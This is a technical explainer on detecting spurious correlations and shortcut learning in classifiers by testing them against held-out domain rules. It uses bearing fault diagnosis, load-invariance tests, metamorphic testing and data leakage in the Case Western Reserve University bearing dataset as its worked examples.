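# Using domain rules as held-out tests for spurious correlations in classifiers

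## Spurious correlations in classifiers and why ordinary test sets miss them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Hospitals use classifiers to look for disease in X-rays, and factories use them to look for faults in machines. A classifier can score well without recognising the disease or the fault, by relying on some other variable in the data that is correlated with it. One way to detect this is to check the classifier's answers against facts that experts know from physics, logic or medicine, and that nobody used to build it. The practice has no settled name. Work on it appears in fault diagnosis, software testing, medical imaging and neurosymbolic AI (the combination of neural networks with logical reasoning), and not all of the researchers set out to detect this failure.

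Developers usually train a classifier on examples instead of writing its decision procedure by hand. They attach the correct category (the label) to each example, then run a training algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the average error on those examples. They measure the classifier's accuracy on a test set, usually a random portion of the collected examples that they set aside before training. Neither training nor testing involves stating why an input deserves its label.

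### The load detector

Suppose a factory wants a classifier that detects faulty machines from their vibration. Its engineers gather 200 recordings, half from faulty machines and half from healthy ones. Most of the faulty machines were running under high load when recorded, and most of the healthy ones under low load. The table compares these recordings with a balanced collection and shows how a classifier that has learned only "high load means faulty" performs on each.

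| Recordings | High load | Low load | Load detector correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected, faulty | 90 | 10 | 90 of 100 |
| Collected, healthy | 10 | 90 | 90 of 100 |
| Balanced, faulty | 50 | 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Balanced, healthy | 50 | 50 | 50 of 100 |

The load detector classifies 180 of the 200 collected recordings (90%) correctly but only half of the balanced ones, which is no better than chance.

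A random test set does not reveal this. If the engineers set aside 40 of the 200 recordings at random, they can expect about 18 faulty machines at high load, 18 healthy ones at low load and only 4 recordings that go against the pattern. The load detector gets 36 of the 40 right, again 90%. Collecting two million recordings in the same proportions would make that figure more precise, but it still wouldn't show whether a classifier detects faults or only load.

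The random test set can even give the wrong classifier the higher score. Suppose a genuine fault detector picks up a faint trace of damage and is right for 80% of recordings at either load. It scores 80% on the random test set, which is lower than the load detector's score. Combining the two doesn't help, because the highest score comes from using load alone and ignoring the trace of damage. At high load, the genuine detector would call 26 recordings healthy: 8 of the 10 healthy machines and, wrongly, 18 of the 90 faulty ones. Even for those 26, "faulty" is right more often than "healthy". At low load, the same is true with the labels swapped.

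### Confounds, spurious correlations and shortcuts

In this example, load is a confound, a variable that is correlated with the label in the data but is not what the engineers want the classifier to recognise. The association between load and label is a spurious correlation because it holds in the collected data but not where the factory will use the classifier. A shortcut is a decision strategy, such as "high load means faulty", that relies on a spurious correlation.

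Definitions of "spurious" vary. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, say the correlations are called spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), counts as spurious any correlation between the label and a feature that is not relevant to solving the task as intended. Under that definition, even a perfect correlation can be spurious, as it would be if all 100 faulty recordings came from high load and all 100 healthy ones from low load. The survey also advises keeping the word "confounder" for its meaning in causal inference, a common cause of two other variables, although many machine-learning papers use it for any feature the model wrongly relies on. "Confound" as used above has the looser meaning, since load need not cause the fault.

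The same survey distinguishes two origins of spurious correlations, and the load example could have either. Machines run at high load may break more often, in which case the correlation exists in the world as well as in the data. Or technicians may have turned up the load on machines they already suspected, in which case the correlation comes from how they collected the recordings. The engineers need to know which, because careful sampling removes only the correlation that sampling produced. Whether load is irrelevant depends on the purpose. A manager who wants a rough guess at which machines will need repair this year may be happy to use load.

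These numbers do not come from a real factory, but load does change sensor readings. *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis* (2025) describes how both speed and load alter vibration signals, with speed usually having the stronger effect because it directly changes the frequencies that excite the machine. In *Learning to Hear Broken Motors* (2025), researchers trained a classifier of induction-motor faults on data from a single phase at full load. Its F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed faults and false reports) peaked near 0.99 at full load and fell to about 0.02 at zero load. Because load did not vary in the training set, the classifier could not have used it as a clue to the label, so the result shows sensitivity to load rather than a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*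 cites a closer match to the load detector from sheet-metal manufacturing, where models that predicted product quality from sensor data relied on production speed and gave less weight to the forces that mattered.

### From Clever Hans to shortcut learning

Researchers often call this kind of failure the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof, and in 1904 a commission found no trickery. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he then varied whether the questioner knew the answer, which the public exhibitions had left constant. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials in which nobody present did. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that tiredness could not explain the difference. He also fitted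 Hans with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when the questioner was in view and 6% when the questioner was out of view, so the discomfort of the blinders was not the cause. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners unknowingly made when he reached the right number.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes many such cases in machine learning in the same terms. It treats a trained network as a decision rule and groups rules by the data they work on. Of the rules that fit the training examples, only some also work on new examples from the same source (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., data), and fewer still work on data that differ systematically from the training data (out-of-distribution data). The paper defines a shortcut as a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but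 fails on out-of-distribution data.

Their demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Classifying these images by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position works equally well. A simple three-layer network learned position. It did very well on new images with the same layout but dropped to random guessing once the researchers controlled for position. Three of the same authors wrote in The Gradient's *Shortcuts* that shape and position were both valid solutions under the training set-up, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape.

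Chance can determine which solution a network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) repeatedly trained the same systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The resulting models scored alike on held-out data but behaved differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. In the load example, if all faulty recordings are at high load and all healthy ones at low load, a perfect fault detector and a load detector would both score 100%, and the seed might determine which one the engineers get. They therefore can't assume that a verdict on one trained classifier applies to the next, even if they train it on the same data with the same code.

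Measuring accuracy by group solves part of the problem. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, and recommend averaging accuracy over groups as a more reliable estimate. A group is one combination of label and confound, such as "healthy, high load". The load detector scores 100% in two of its four groups and 0% in the other two, so its average group accuracy is 50% even on the confounded recordings. But the engineers can compute this only if somebody recorded the load and the rare groups contain enough recordings. In the test set of 40, each rare group has about two. Delzer and Bender found that such small groups made model selection unreliable, and that an automatic method for recovering missing group labels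 worked poorly when the groups were severely imbalanced. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) points out that without group labels, it is hard to tell a robust model from one that is "right for the wrong reasons".

### What a domain rule adds

A domain rule is a constraint, known from physics, logic or expert knowledge, that correct predictions must satisfy under stated conditions. One rule for the factory might be that changing a machine's load for a few minutes neither causes nor repairs a fault. A machine that was healthy at low load is therefore still healthy at high load shortly afterwards, and a correct classifier labels it healthy both times.

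To test this, the engineers record ten machines at low load and again at high load. The load detector outputs "healthy" at low load and "faulty" at high load for all ten, breaking the rule every time. The engineers don't need to know which machines are faulty, since the rule only requires the two outputs to agree. The rule is the new information. It comes from knowledge of how machines behave, and it would still hold if the original 200 labels had matched load perfectly. Pfungst similarly relied on knowing that an animal able to read a number can read it whether or not the questioner has seen the card.

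D'Amour and colleagues use the word "contract" for an explicit statement of how a model should behave, and "stress test" for an evaluation that could show the contract to be false. A domain rule is such a contract, though their aim was to show how much equally accurate models differ. Geirhos and colleagues similarly require a good out-of-distribution test to have a well-defined intended solution. The load rule defines the solution well enough for a test because it rules out answers that change with the load, even though it does not give the right answer for any machine.

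A rule can mislead in several ways. A classifier that labels every machine "healthy" never breaks the load rule, so passing the test means little without an ordinary accuracy score. Breaking the rule also doesn't prove that a classifier relies on a shortcut. The genuine fault detector from earlier, right 80% of the time, would give conflicting answers for about 32 machines in 100 if its errors at the two loads were unrelated. The rule must also hold for what the sensor can detect. If a small crack produces no measurable vibration until the machine works hard, different answers at the two loads may both be reasonable readings of the signal, and the engineers must restrict the rule to loads at which the fault is detectable.

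### Holding out a rule

Held-out examples are recordings that the training algorithm never saw, but they usually come from the same collection as the training data and carry the same confounds. In bearing studies they may not be new in a useful sense, since recordings of one physical bearing can end up on both sides of the split. A held-out rule, by contrast, is a piece of knowledge that played no part in training, tuning or choosing between candidate models.

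A rule is no longer held out once engineers use it in training, even if they test the classifier on new machines. They might add pairs of recordings of the same machine at two loads to the training data, or penalise the classifier during training whenever its answers for the two recordings differ. Some of the correction methods that Delzer and Bender review work in this way, for instance by penalising a network for relying on parts of an image that an expert has marked as irrelevant. Such training may well produce a better classifier, but following the rule then shows that the training worked on this point, and is weaker evidence that the classifier recognises faults. The evidence is also weaker, though the reason is less obvious, when engineers train twenty versions and keep the one that breaks the rule least often.

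### Rule tests among other detection methods

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* sorts methods for detecting shortcuts into four families. Methods based on model utility assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than relevant features, so they identify the examples that a small or barely trained network gets right. Perturbation methods change the input systematically and measure the effect on the model's performance. Explanation methods show which parts of the input the model relied on, typically as heatmaps, and an expert judges whether those parts make sense. Causal methods use data from interventions, or a model of how the data arose, to estimate a feature's actual effect.

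The load rule fits best among the perturbation methods, in the subgroup where researchers use domain knowledge to design the changes by hand. The survey's examples in this subgroup come from audio. In the "method of irrelevant transformations" from music analysis, for instance, a researcher slightly adjusts a recording's equalisation, or crops an irrelevant part, and checks whether the system's performance changes. Other rule tests belong elsewhere. An engineer who compares a heatmap with the frequencies that physics predicts for a fault is using an explanation method, and physically changing the load on a machine is a causal intervention. Checking whether several outputs logically contradict one another has no obvious place in the four families, because the families differ in how they obtain evidence about a model, while rule tests are grouped by their use of domain knowledge as the standard.

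According to the survey, many detection methods still depend on a person to decide, at the end, whether a feature is spurious. With a domain rule, the expert makes much of that decision beforehand by writing down what must not change the answer. This work is still specific to the task, and a rule about load will not catch a classifier that relies on the sensor's position.

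## How a domain rule is turned into a held-out test

Under the factory's load rule, a short change of load neither causes nor repairs a fault. To test a classifier against this rule, the engineers must first state when it applies, choose recordings and decide what result would count as a failure. They must also measure how often the classifier's label changes when the load stays the same, because sensor noise alone can change the label. They then count how often the classifier breaks the rule and check whether those label changes track the load.

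### Four kinds of rule

In the table, x is an input such as a vibration recording, h(x) is the label the classifier gives it, and s(x) is a numerical score such as an estimate of damage.

| Kind of rule | Formula | Example for a bearing |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | h(T(x)) = h(x) | T is a change of load. The label stays the same. |
| Direction (monotonicity) | s(x₁) ≤ s(x₂) | x₂ is a later recording of the same unrepaired bearing. The damage score does not fall. |
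| Exclusion or implication | A(x) ≤ B(x), where A and B equal 1 if the classifier gives that label and 0 if it does not | A is "outer-race fault" and B is "bearing fault". The classifier never gives A without B. |
| Necessary evidence | if h(x) = k, then h(R(x)) ≠ k | R removes the vibration that fault k produces. The label k disappears. |

The formula for implication also covers exclusion. If a bearing can't be both healthy and damaged on its inner race, then "healthy" implies "not inner-race fault". This rule can only test a classifier that can output several labels at once, because one that always outputs exactly one label can't break it.

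A necessary-evidence test is easier to interpret when the classifier fails it than when it passes. If the classifier still outputs "outer-race fault" after the engineers remove every trace of outer-race damage from the recording, it must be relying on something else. If the label disappears, the classifier may have relied on the damage, or the label may have changed because the editing made the recording so unusual.

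The invariance, direction and necessary-evidence rules are what software testers call metamorphic relations. Each compares the outputs for two related inputs and states how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Such rules are useful when nobody can look up a program's correct output, which testers call the oracle problem. In *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs*, Sherin, Khan and Iqbal (2019) reviewed 37 papers published up to January 2019 and described metamorphic testing as the most popular technique for machine-learning programs. They found too little empirical evidence to compare how well the techniques work.

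### Working out when a bearing rule applies

A ball bearing has an inner ring (the inner race) that turns with the shaft, an outer race that stays still, and balls that roll between them in a cage. If the outer race has a small pit, each ball strikes it in passing. The strikes repeat at a rate that depends only on the bearing's geometry and the shaft speed, which engineers call the characteristic frequency of that fault. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) gives the standard formulas:

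outer race: (n/2) f (1 − (d/D) cos φ)

inner race: (n/2) f (1 + (d/D) cos φ)

Here n is the number of balls, f the number of shaft turns per second, d the diameter of a ball, and D the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres. The contact angle φ is the slant at which the balls press on the races. In the simplest case it is zero, so cos φ is 1.

The formulas follow from how the balls roll. The inner race has a diameter of about D − d, so its surface moves at πf(D − d). A ball rolling between this surface and the stationary outer race travels at half that speed. Its path around the bearing is πD long, so it completes (f/2)(1 − d/D) circuits per second. Multiplying by n gives the rate at which balls pass a pit in the outer race. A pit in the inner race turns in the same direction as the balls but faster, so subtracting the balls' rate from f and multiplying by n gives the inner-race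 formula.

The recordings in Case Western Reserve University's *Bearing Data Center*, a widely used benchmark, come from a 2-horsepower motor whose bearings researchers damaged on purpose. For the bearing at the motor's drive end, *From Noise to Prognosis* (2026) gives fault frequencies of 3.585 times shaft speed for the outer race and 5.415 times for the inner race. These multiples add up to 9, the number of balls, as they should because the d/D terms cancel. Their difference divided by 9 gives a d/D of about 0.203. The manufacturer NSK lists nine balls of 7.938 mm for a bearing of the same standard size. At 1,797 revolutions per minute, or 29.95 per second, balls would strike a pit in the outer race 107 times per second (107 Hz) and one in the inner race 162 times per second.

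The motor's speed changes with the load, so engineers must calculate the fault frequency from the speed of each recording. The Case Western motor turned at 1,797 revolutions per minute with no load and at 1,730 with a load of 3 horsepower, which lowers the outer-race frequency from 107 to 103 Hz. *From Noise to Prognosis* uses recordings of three fault types, each at a different speed, so a classifier trained only on recordings chosen this way could tell the faults apart by speed alone.

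The formulas also need a tolerance. *Calculate Characteristic Frequencies and Orders*, a guide from the measuring-equipment maker NI, notes that the formulas assume the balls roll without slipping. Real balls slip a little, and the Case Western researchers wrote down speed and load by hand, which leaves room for small errors. The engineers might allow 2% either way and look for outer-race strikes between about 105 and 110 Hz and inner-race strikes between about 159 and 165 Hz. The two bands are well apart, and neither contains a whole multiple of the shaft speed, so they also exclude the vibration that an unbalanced shaft produces at those multiples.

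The engineers can use these frequencies to decide when the load rule applies. A pit in the outer race stays in one place, and Case Western Reserve University notes that the pit's position relative to the load zone, the part of the race that carries the load, directly affects the vibration. Researchers there recorded pits at three positions to measure this effect. A pit outside the load zone might therefore produce no detectable strikes at low load. For damaged bearings, the engineers can restrict the rule to pairs of recordings in which the strikes stand out from the background at both loads, so that a missing signal can't explain a change in the label.

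A necessary-evidence test has to remove more than the characteristic frequency. A pit in the inner race moves through the load zone once per turn of the shaft, so its strikes grow stronger and weaker at that rate. This adds peaks about 30 Hz to either side of the 162 Hz peak, and further peaks appear at multiples of the characteristic frequency. A classifier could legitimately recognise the fault from any of these, so leaving them in could make a good classifier fail the test.

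### Screening the rule

Even a correct law of physics can make a poor test. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a screening procedure for this problem. The work comes from software testing, and the procedure was tested on surrogates, neural networks that approximate slow physical simulations. Although the aim was not to find shortcuts in classifiers, a broken rule is ambiguous for much the same reasons in both settings. The rule may not hold for the case in question, the change may have pushed the input outside the range where the rule is valid, the tolerance may be too strict for the accuracy of the measurement, or the model may be wrong.

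Their rubric has six questions, which a tester answers before accepting a candidate rule. The right-hand column below applies them to the load rule.

| Question | Answer for the load rule |
|---|---|
| What justifies the rule? | A few minutes at a different load neither cause nor repair a fault. |
| What changes, and what must stay the same? | The load changes. The bearing, its mounting and the sensor position stay the same. |
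| Does the case keep its physical meaning after the change? | Yes within the machine's normal range, but not if an overload could damage the bearing. |
| Can the tester check the rule from the model's outputs? | Yes, by comparing two labels. |
| What is the measure, and where does its tolerance come from? | The share of pairs in which the label changes, compared with repeated recordings at one load. |
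| What can a violation mean, and what can it not mean? | The output depends on load or on something that changes with load. It does not show which. |

The tester uses the rubric to decide whether to keep the rule, keep it only as a stress test because its conditions hold only approximately, reject it, or defer it until more evidence is available. For each rule kept, the tester fills in a relation card with its justification, the starting cases, the change to the input, the conditions, the measure, the tolerance and its source, the exclusions, and what a failure would mean. The engineers' card for the load rule would name the two loads and exclude damaged bearings with no detectable strikes at one of the loads.

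A test can then end in one of six verdicts: "pass", "fail", "skip" (a condition is missing), "out of relation domain" (the changed case lies outside the rule's range), "numerical-tolerance issue" (the violation is too small to separate from measurement error) or "inconclusive" (the records are insufficient). Li and colleagues count a violation against the model only when it is large and the changed case lies within the rule's range.

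Their main example is MeshGraphNets, a network that predicts the velocity of fluid flowing along a channel and around a cylinder at each point of an irregular mesh. One candidate rule was mirror symmetry, which requires the predicted flow to flip when a tester flips the channel from top to bottom. In the benchmark, however, the cylinder sits 7.2 mm off centre and the flipped mesh points don't land on the original ones, so Li and colleagues kept mirror symmetry only as a stress test. The network failed in all ten frames they tried, typically by about four times the error they had estimated for the mismatched points. They did not treat this as proof of a fault in the network, because the mismatch might have inflated the result.

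To settle the question, they built a perfectly symmetrical mesh with no cylinder, where the rule applies exactly. The network failed there too. Its relative error was 1.10, meaning the discrepancy was 1.1 times as large as the quantity itself, and the tolerance was one millionth. Its typical error in predicting the next step of an ordinary flow was only about 0.02, so the usual accuracy score did not reveal the problem. Six trained versions of the network failed all 18 of these tests. The artificial mesh was unlike the training data, so these results do not show how large the error would be in normal use.

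Another candidate was conservation of mass. If a fluid can't be compressed, as much must flow out of each small region as flows in. When Li and colleagues measured this balance on their mesh, even the correct flow from the original simulation appeared out of balance. A strict tolerance therefore couldn't separate the network's errors from measurement errors, so they deferred the rule. They checked only whether the network's imbalance exceeded the simulation's by more than half, which it never did in 162 comparisons. In another dataset, of air flowing past a wing, the air's density varied by a factor of about 2.25, so they rejected the incompressible version of the rule.

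Few plausible-sounding rules survived this screening. Li and colleagues had three language models propose 25 rules without seeing the rubric, and a panel of models rejected 13 and deferred 6. No human experts took part, so the comparison does not show how many of an engineer's own ideas would survive.

Several good rules can also miss the same fault. Li and colleagues inserted ten faults into the prediction software, and their rules detected five. One of the undetected faults set the sideways velocity to zero everywhere. Flipping the channel or renumbering the mesh points doesn't change a velocity that is zero everywhere, so neither the mirror rule nor the renumbering rule could detect the fault. When the same fault affected only 99% of the points, the renumbering rule detected it in all six versions of the network.

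### Measuring the noise floor and the violation rate

Suppose the engineers test a bearing classifier against the load rule. They take ten bearings, five undamaged and five with a pit in one of the races. For each bearing, they record 40 pairs, each with one recording at low load and another at high load a few minutes later. Public data can supply similar pairs, since the Case Western researchers put each damaged bearing back into the motor and recorded it at several loads. All the results that follow are invented.

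Before they run the classifier, the engineers write down what will count as a failure. The classifier fails if, for at least nine of the ten bearings, its label changes more often between loads than between repeated recordings at one load. If they chose the threshold afterwards, they could always find one that the classifier passes.

The repeated recordings provide the noise floor, the violation rate expected from measurement noise alone. The engineers record another 40 pairs for each bearing without changing the load, and the label changes in 16 of these 400 pairs, or 4%. Apart from the constant load, the repeats must match the real test. If somebody removes and refits the sensor whenever the load changes, they must do the same between the repeats. Otherwise the noise floor will be too low, and the engineers will mistake the effect of refitting the sensor for an effect of the load.

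The violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of cases to which the rule applies. In the load-changed pairs, the label changes 60 times in 400, or 15%. Noise at the 4% level would account for about 16 of those changes. A confidence interval shows how precise the figure is. For an observed rate p in N cases, the 95% Wilson interval, which Li and colleagues also use for some of their results, is

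(p + z²/2N ± z √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96.

This interval always stays between 0% and 100%, unlike the one given by the simplest formula. It is 11.8 to 18.8% for the violation rate and 2.5 to 6.4% for the noise floor. The two ranges do not overlap, which seems to show that the violation rate is above the noise floor.

### Why 400 pairs from ten bearings are not 400 cases

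These intervals are too narrow because the formula treats the 400 pairs as independent. The pairs come from only ten bearings, and all the pairs from one bearing share its damage, mounting and any other peculiarity. The 60 label changes might be spread evenly, six per bearing, or one bearing might account for 40 and another for 20. The violation rate is 15% in both cases, but the uneven spread would mostly show that something is unusual about two bearings.

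The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if pairs from the same bearing are no more alike than pairs from different bearings, and 1 if all pairs from a bearing give the same result. With m pairs per bearing, N pairs provide about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, the engineers' 400 pairs provide only as much information as about 45 independent pairs. The interval for the violation rate then widens to about 7 to 28%. If the repeated recordings are equally alike, the interval for the noise floor widens to about 1 to 14%, so the two intervals now overlap.

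The engineers need more bearings, because making more recordings of the same ones would barely help. With ten bearings and a ρ of 0.2, even an unlimited number of pairs would give no more information than 50 independent pairs.

This is why their criterion counts bearings and compares each one with itself. If load made no difference, a bearing's label would be as likely to change more often between loads as less often, leaving ties aside. The chance that at least nine of ten bearings would show more changes between loads would then be about 1%. Li and colleagues are similarly cautious about their mirror tests on the benchmark flows. They extended the tests to six trained versions of the network and three flows, and all 180 tests failed. Consecutive frames of a flow are not independent, so Li and colleagues use this count only to describe those tests, not to estimate a general failure rate.

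### Checking whether the violations follow the load

Suppose the label changes more often between loads for nine of the ten bearings, so the classifier fails the test. The engineers still don't know whether it has learned "high load means faulty", because it might be unstable whenever a recording differs slightly from those in the training data.

The direction of the changes helps distinguish these explanations. If the classifier relies on load, most changes should go from "healthy" at low load to "faulty" at high load. General instability would produce changes in both directions. Suppose 52 of the 60 changes go from "healthy" to "faulty". This fits a classifier that relies on load, but it would also fit one that detects small pits only at high load, especially if the engineers' check for visible strikes was too lenient.

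The undamaged bearings can rule out that alternative. They have no pit to detect, so a change to "faulty" at high load is an error. If 31 of the 52 changes come from undamaged bearings, better detection at high load can't explain the pattern. The engineers can also try intermediate loads. A classifier that relies on load should label bearings "faulty" more often as the load rises.

The engineers also need to consider what else changes with the load. The Case Western motor slows by nearly 4% between no load and 3 horsepower, and a classifier might respond to the speed. The engineers can repeat the test while keeping the motor's speed constant, then vary the speed at a constant load. If the label changes only with the speed, the load rule has still exposed a real problem, but they need to balance speed in the next set of training data.

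### How a rule loses its independence

Engineers usually want a model to obey physics, so they often build physical knowledge into it. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews 212 studies that do this for fault diagnosis, remaining-life prediction and related tasks. In these studies, physical knowledge enters through the training data, the model's design or the training algorithm, or through a hybrid system that combines a separate physical model with a learned one. Each approach affects what a later test with the same rule can show.

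Building a rule into a model's design can make violations impossible. For example, Li and colleagues' networks process the mesh in a way that guarantees the same flow however a tester numbers the mesh points. The networks passed that test perfectly, and Li and colleagues treat the result only as a check that the software works. Choosing the inputs can have a similar effect. The processing in *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* begins by calculating bands around the characteristic frequencies. If a model receives only such bands, its reliance on them is unsurprising.

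Engineers can also build a rule into the training data through data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. For example, they might make each vibration recording stronger or weaker to imitate a different load and give the copy the same label. The classifier may then learn to ignore vibration strength but still recognise high load from the slight drop in speed. It would pass a test that uses copies altered in the same way but fail one that uses real changes of load.

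To enforce a rule through the training algorithm, engineers usually add a penalty to the quantity that training reduces (the loss):

total loss = prediction error + λ × size of the violations

A larger λ pushes the model harder towards the rule. Braun and colleagues describe an example in which Fassi and colleagues added penalties so that a power transistor's predicted remaining life would fall steadily and stay within limits.

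Tefera, Van Baelen and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Learning of Data-driven Health Indicator Models An Application on Bearings*, used a related method that enforces constraints without balancing several penalties. Their model produces a health indicator, a number from 1 (healthy bearing) to 0 (failed). They trained it to move in one direction over time, to stay between 0 and 1, and to agree with the trend in vibration energy. It scored better than a conventional model on measures they call trendability, robustness and consistency. When they examined the constraints separately, each improved a different measure. The direction constraint improved trendability, and another model whose loss enforced direction more explicitly scored even higher on it. Meire et al. (2025), in *Constraint Guided Autoencoders for Joint Optimization of Condition Indicator Estimation*, also enforced steady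 movement in one direction during training and reported that it improved.

Both groups wanted to build better indicators. Their scores cannot rule out a shortcut, because a model that mostly responds to how long the machine has been running would also produce a smooth decline.

Engineers can train on some rules and test on others, but the two sets shouldn't overlap too much. For example, vibration energy tends to rise as a bearing wears, so a model trained to follow the energy will often satisfy the rule that damage never decreases, even without being trained on it. The load rule would be a better held-out test for this model because it concerns changes in load rather than wear.

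Keeping the best of twenty versions also weakens the evidence. Suppose all twenty have a true violation rate of 15% and unrelated errors. On 400 independent pairs, the lowest measured rate would be about 12%. If the pairs carry only as much information as 45 independent ones, it would be about 6%, close to the noise floor of 4%, even though that version is no better than the others. The engineers can avoid this by using one set of bearings to choose a version and another to measure its violation rate. That gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen version, but the rule has still influenced the choice, so they need a rule they have not yet used for an independent check on shortcuts.

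Braun and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed consistently reported better predictions than conventional methods gave, but judged the evidence insufficient for some of the wider claims about problems such as poor generalisation and lack of interpretability. It can be hard to tell which piece of physics helped. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, for instance, added physical knowledge to a model of bearing life in three ways but did not test each one separately. Braun and colleagues call for benchmarks that compare different ways of adding physics.

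Such comparisons are difficult when researchers measure agreement with physics differently. Tefera and colleagues' trendability describes the shape of an indicator over time, while Li and colleagues divide the size of a violation by a tolerance or an estimate of numerical error. Neither can be converted into the 15% from the bearing example. A reader can interpret a violation rate only if the engineers also report the rule and its conditions, the tolerance, the noise floor, the number of separate bearings, and whether they used the rule in training or model selection.

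## Splitting recorded data by load, fault size and sensor in bearing diagnosis

To test the load rule, the engineers recorded the same bearings again at a different load. Researchers who have only an existing dataset can test similar rules by choosing which recordings to train on and which to hold back. In bearing diagnosis, the rule is that a diagnosis must depend on the defect, not on the bearing, load or sensor used for the recording. A classifier that follows this rule should score about as well on unfamiliar bearings as on new recordings of the bearings in its training data. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the classifier relies on something peculiar to the training bearings.

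Researchers in fault diagnosis usually call this problem data leakage. The training and test data share information that will be absent in use, which inflates the test score. The main remedy is a bearing-wise split, in which no physical bearing appears in both sets. Most of the studies below aimed to correct inflated scores, but a bearing-wise split also checks classifiers against physical rules.

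### How the Case Western recordings are organised

The Case Western researchers used electrical discharges to make pits in the inner races, outer races and balls of test bearings. The pits were 7, 14, 21 or 28 thousandths of an inch wide. Each damaged bearing went into either the drive end or the fan end of the motor, with a healthy bearing at the other end. A vibration sensor at each end recorded for about ten seconds at each of four loads, from no load to 3 horsepower. All the recordings without damage came from a single pair of healthy bearings.

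*Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) uses bearings with pits of three sizes. Its selection has one bearing for each combination of motor end, fault type and pit size, or 18 damaged bearings in all. *Test-Training Leakage in Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Condition-Based Maintenance* (Matania, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) counts 416 recordings in the whole dataset but only 12 truly different faults.

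Suppose engineers split these data by load, training on recordings at 0, 1 and 2 horsepower and testing on those at 3. The drive-end bearing with the smallest inner-race pit supplies three training recordings and one test recording. A classifier can label the test recording correctly by detecting the pit, or by recognising the bearing from some other trait and repeating its training label. Load was unrelated to the label, because the researchers recorded every bearing at every load. The split therefore changes the load but leaves bearing identity, which matches the label perfectly, available as a shortcut.

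There are several ways to tell which bearing a recording came from. Researchers take the test rig apart to change the bearing, and Matania and colleagues note that this often alters the vibration for reasons unrelated to the fault. They cite a study by researchers at the bearing manufacturer SKF, in which a model meant to assess fault severity learned the rig's transfer function, which describes how its structure passes vibration to the sensor. Rosa and colleagues cite an older analysis of the Case Western data, in which Smith and Randall found that the assembly of the rig seemed to affect diagnosis more than the size of the pit did.

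Many researchers cut each recording into short windows and then divide the windows at random, which leaks even more. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) reports that its authors found this mistake in their own work. Their windows overlapped by half, so near-duplicates ended up in both the training and the test set. They now keep all windows from a file in the same set and hold out a whole operating condition for each class. This removes the duplicates, but recordings of one bearing can still end up in both sets.

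### A simulation in which bearing identity is a shortcut

*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) simulates this shortcut with 48 bearings, half healthy and half faulty, and 40 samples from each. A sample consists of 51 numbers. Three of them respond to the fault, averaging 1.5 for a faulty bearing and 0 for a healthy one. Each of the other 48 corresponds to one bearing, averaging 8 for that bearing and 0 for the rest. Every number includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The signal identifying each bearing is therefore much stronger than the fault signal, though it has nothing to do with faults.

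No classifier can be expected to exceed 90.30% accuracy on unfamiliar bearings. The best method is to average the three fault numbers and answer "faulty" if the result is above 0.75, halfway between the two averages. Averaging three numbers reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the threshold lies about 1.30 standard deviations from either average. The accuracy is then

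Φ(1.5√3 / 2) ≈ Φ(1.30) ≈ 0.903,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. The signature of a familiar bearing is much easier to detect. A threshold of 4 is four standard deviations from either average, so noise would push a signature across it only about 3 times in 100,000.

Vieira and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a decision tree on these data. Logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, while the decision tree applies at most three yes-or-no tests to a sample. When the test samples came from the training bearings, logistic regression scored above the 90.30% ceiling, which is possible only because the labels of familiar bearings can be predicted from their signatures.

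The leaked test also made logistic regression look better than the tree. It can give each signature its own weight, whereas the tree's three questions cover only a few signatures. On unfamiliar bearings, however, the tree did better once the training data included at least four bearings. Adding training bearings improved the scores on unfamiliar ones and reduced the inflation in the leaked scores, since memorising many signatures is harder than using the three numbers that apply to every bearing.

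### Keeping the trained model fixed

Studies on real data had already found large drops in accuracy under stricter splits. *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset* (Hendriks, Dumond and Knox, 2022) proposed splitting the Case Western data by pit size. Rosa and colleagues report that leading neural networks in that paper were 95% accurate with a split by load and 53% accurate with a split by pit size.

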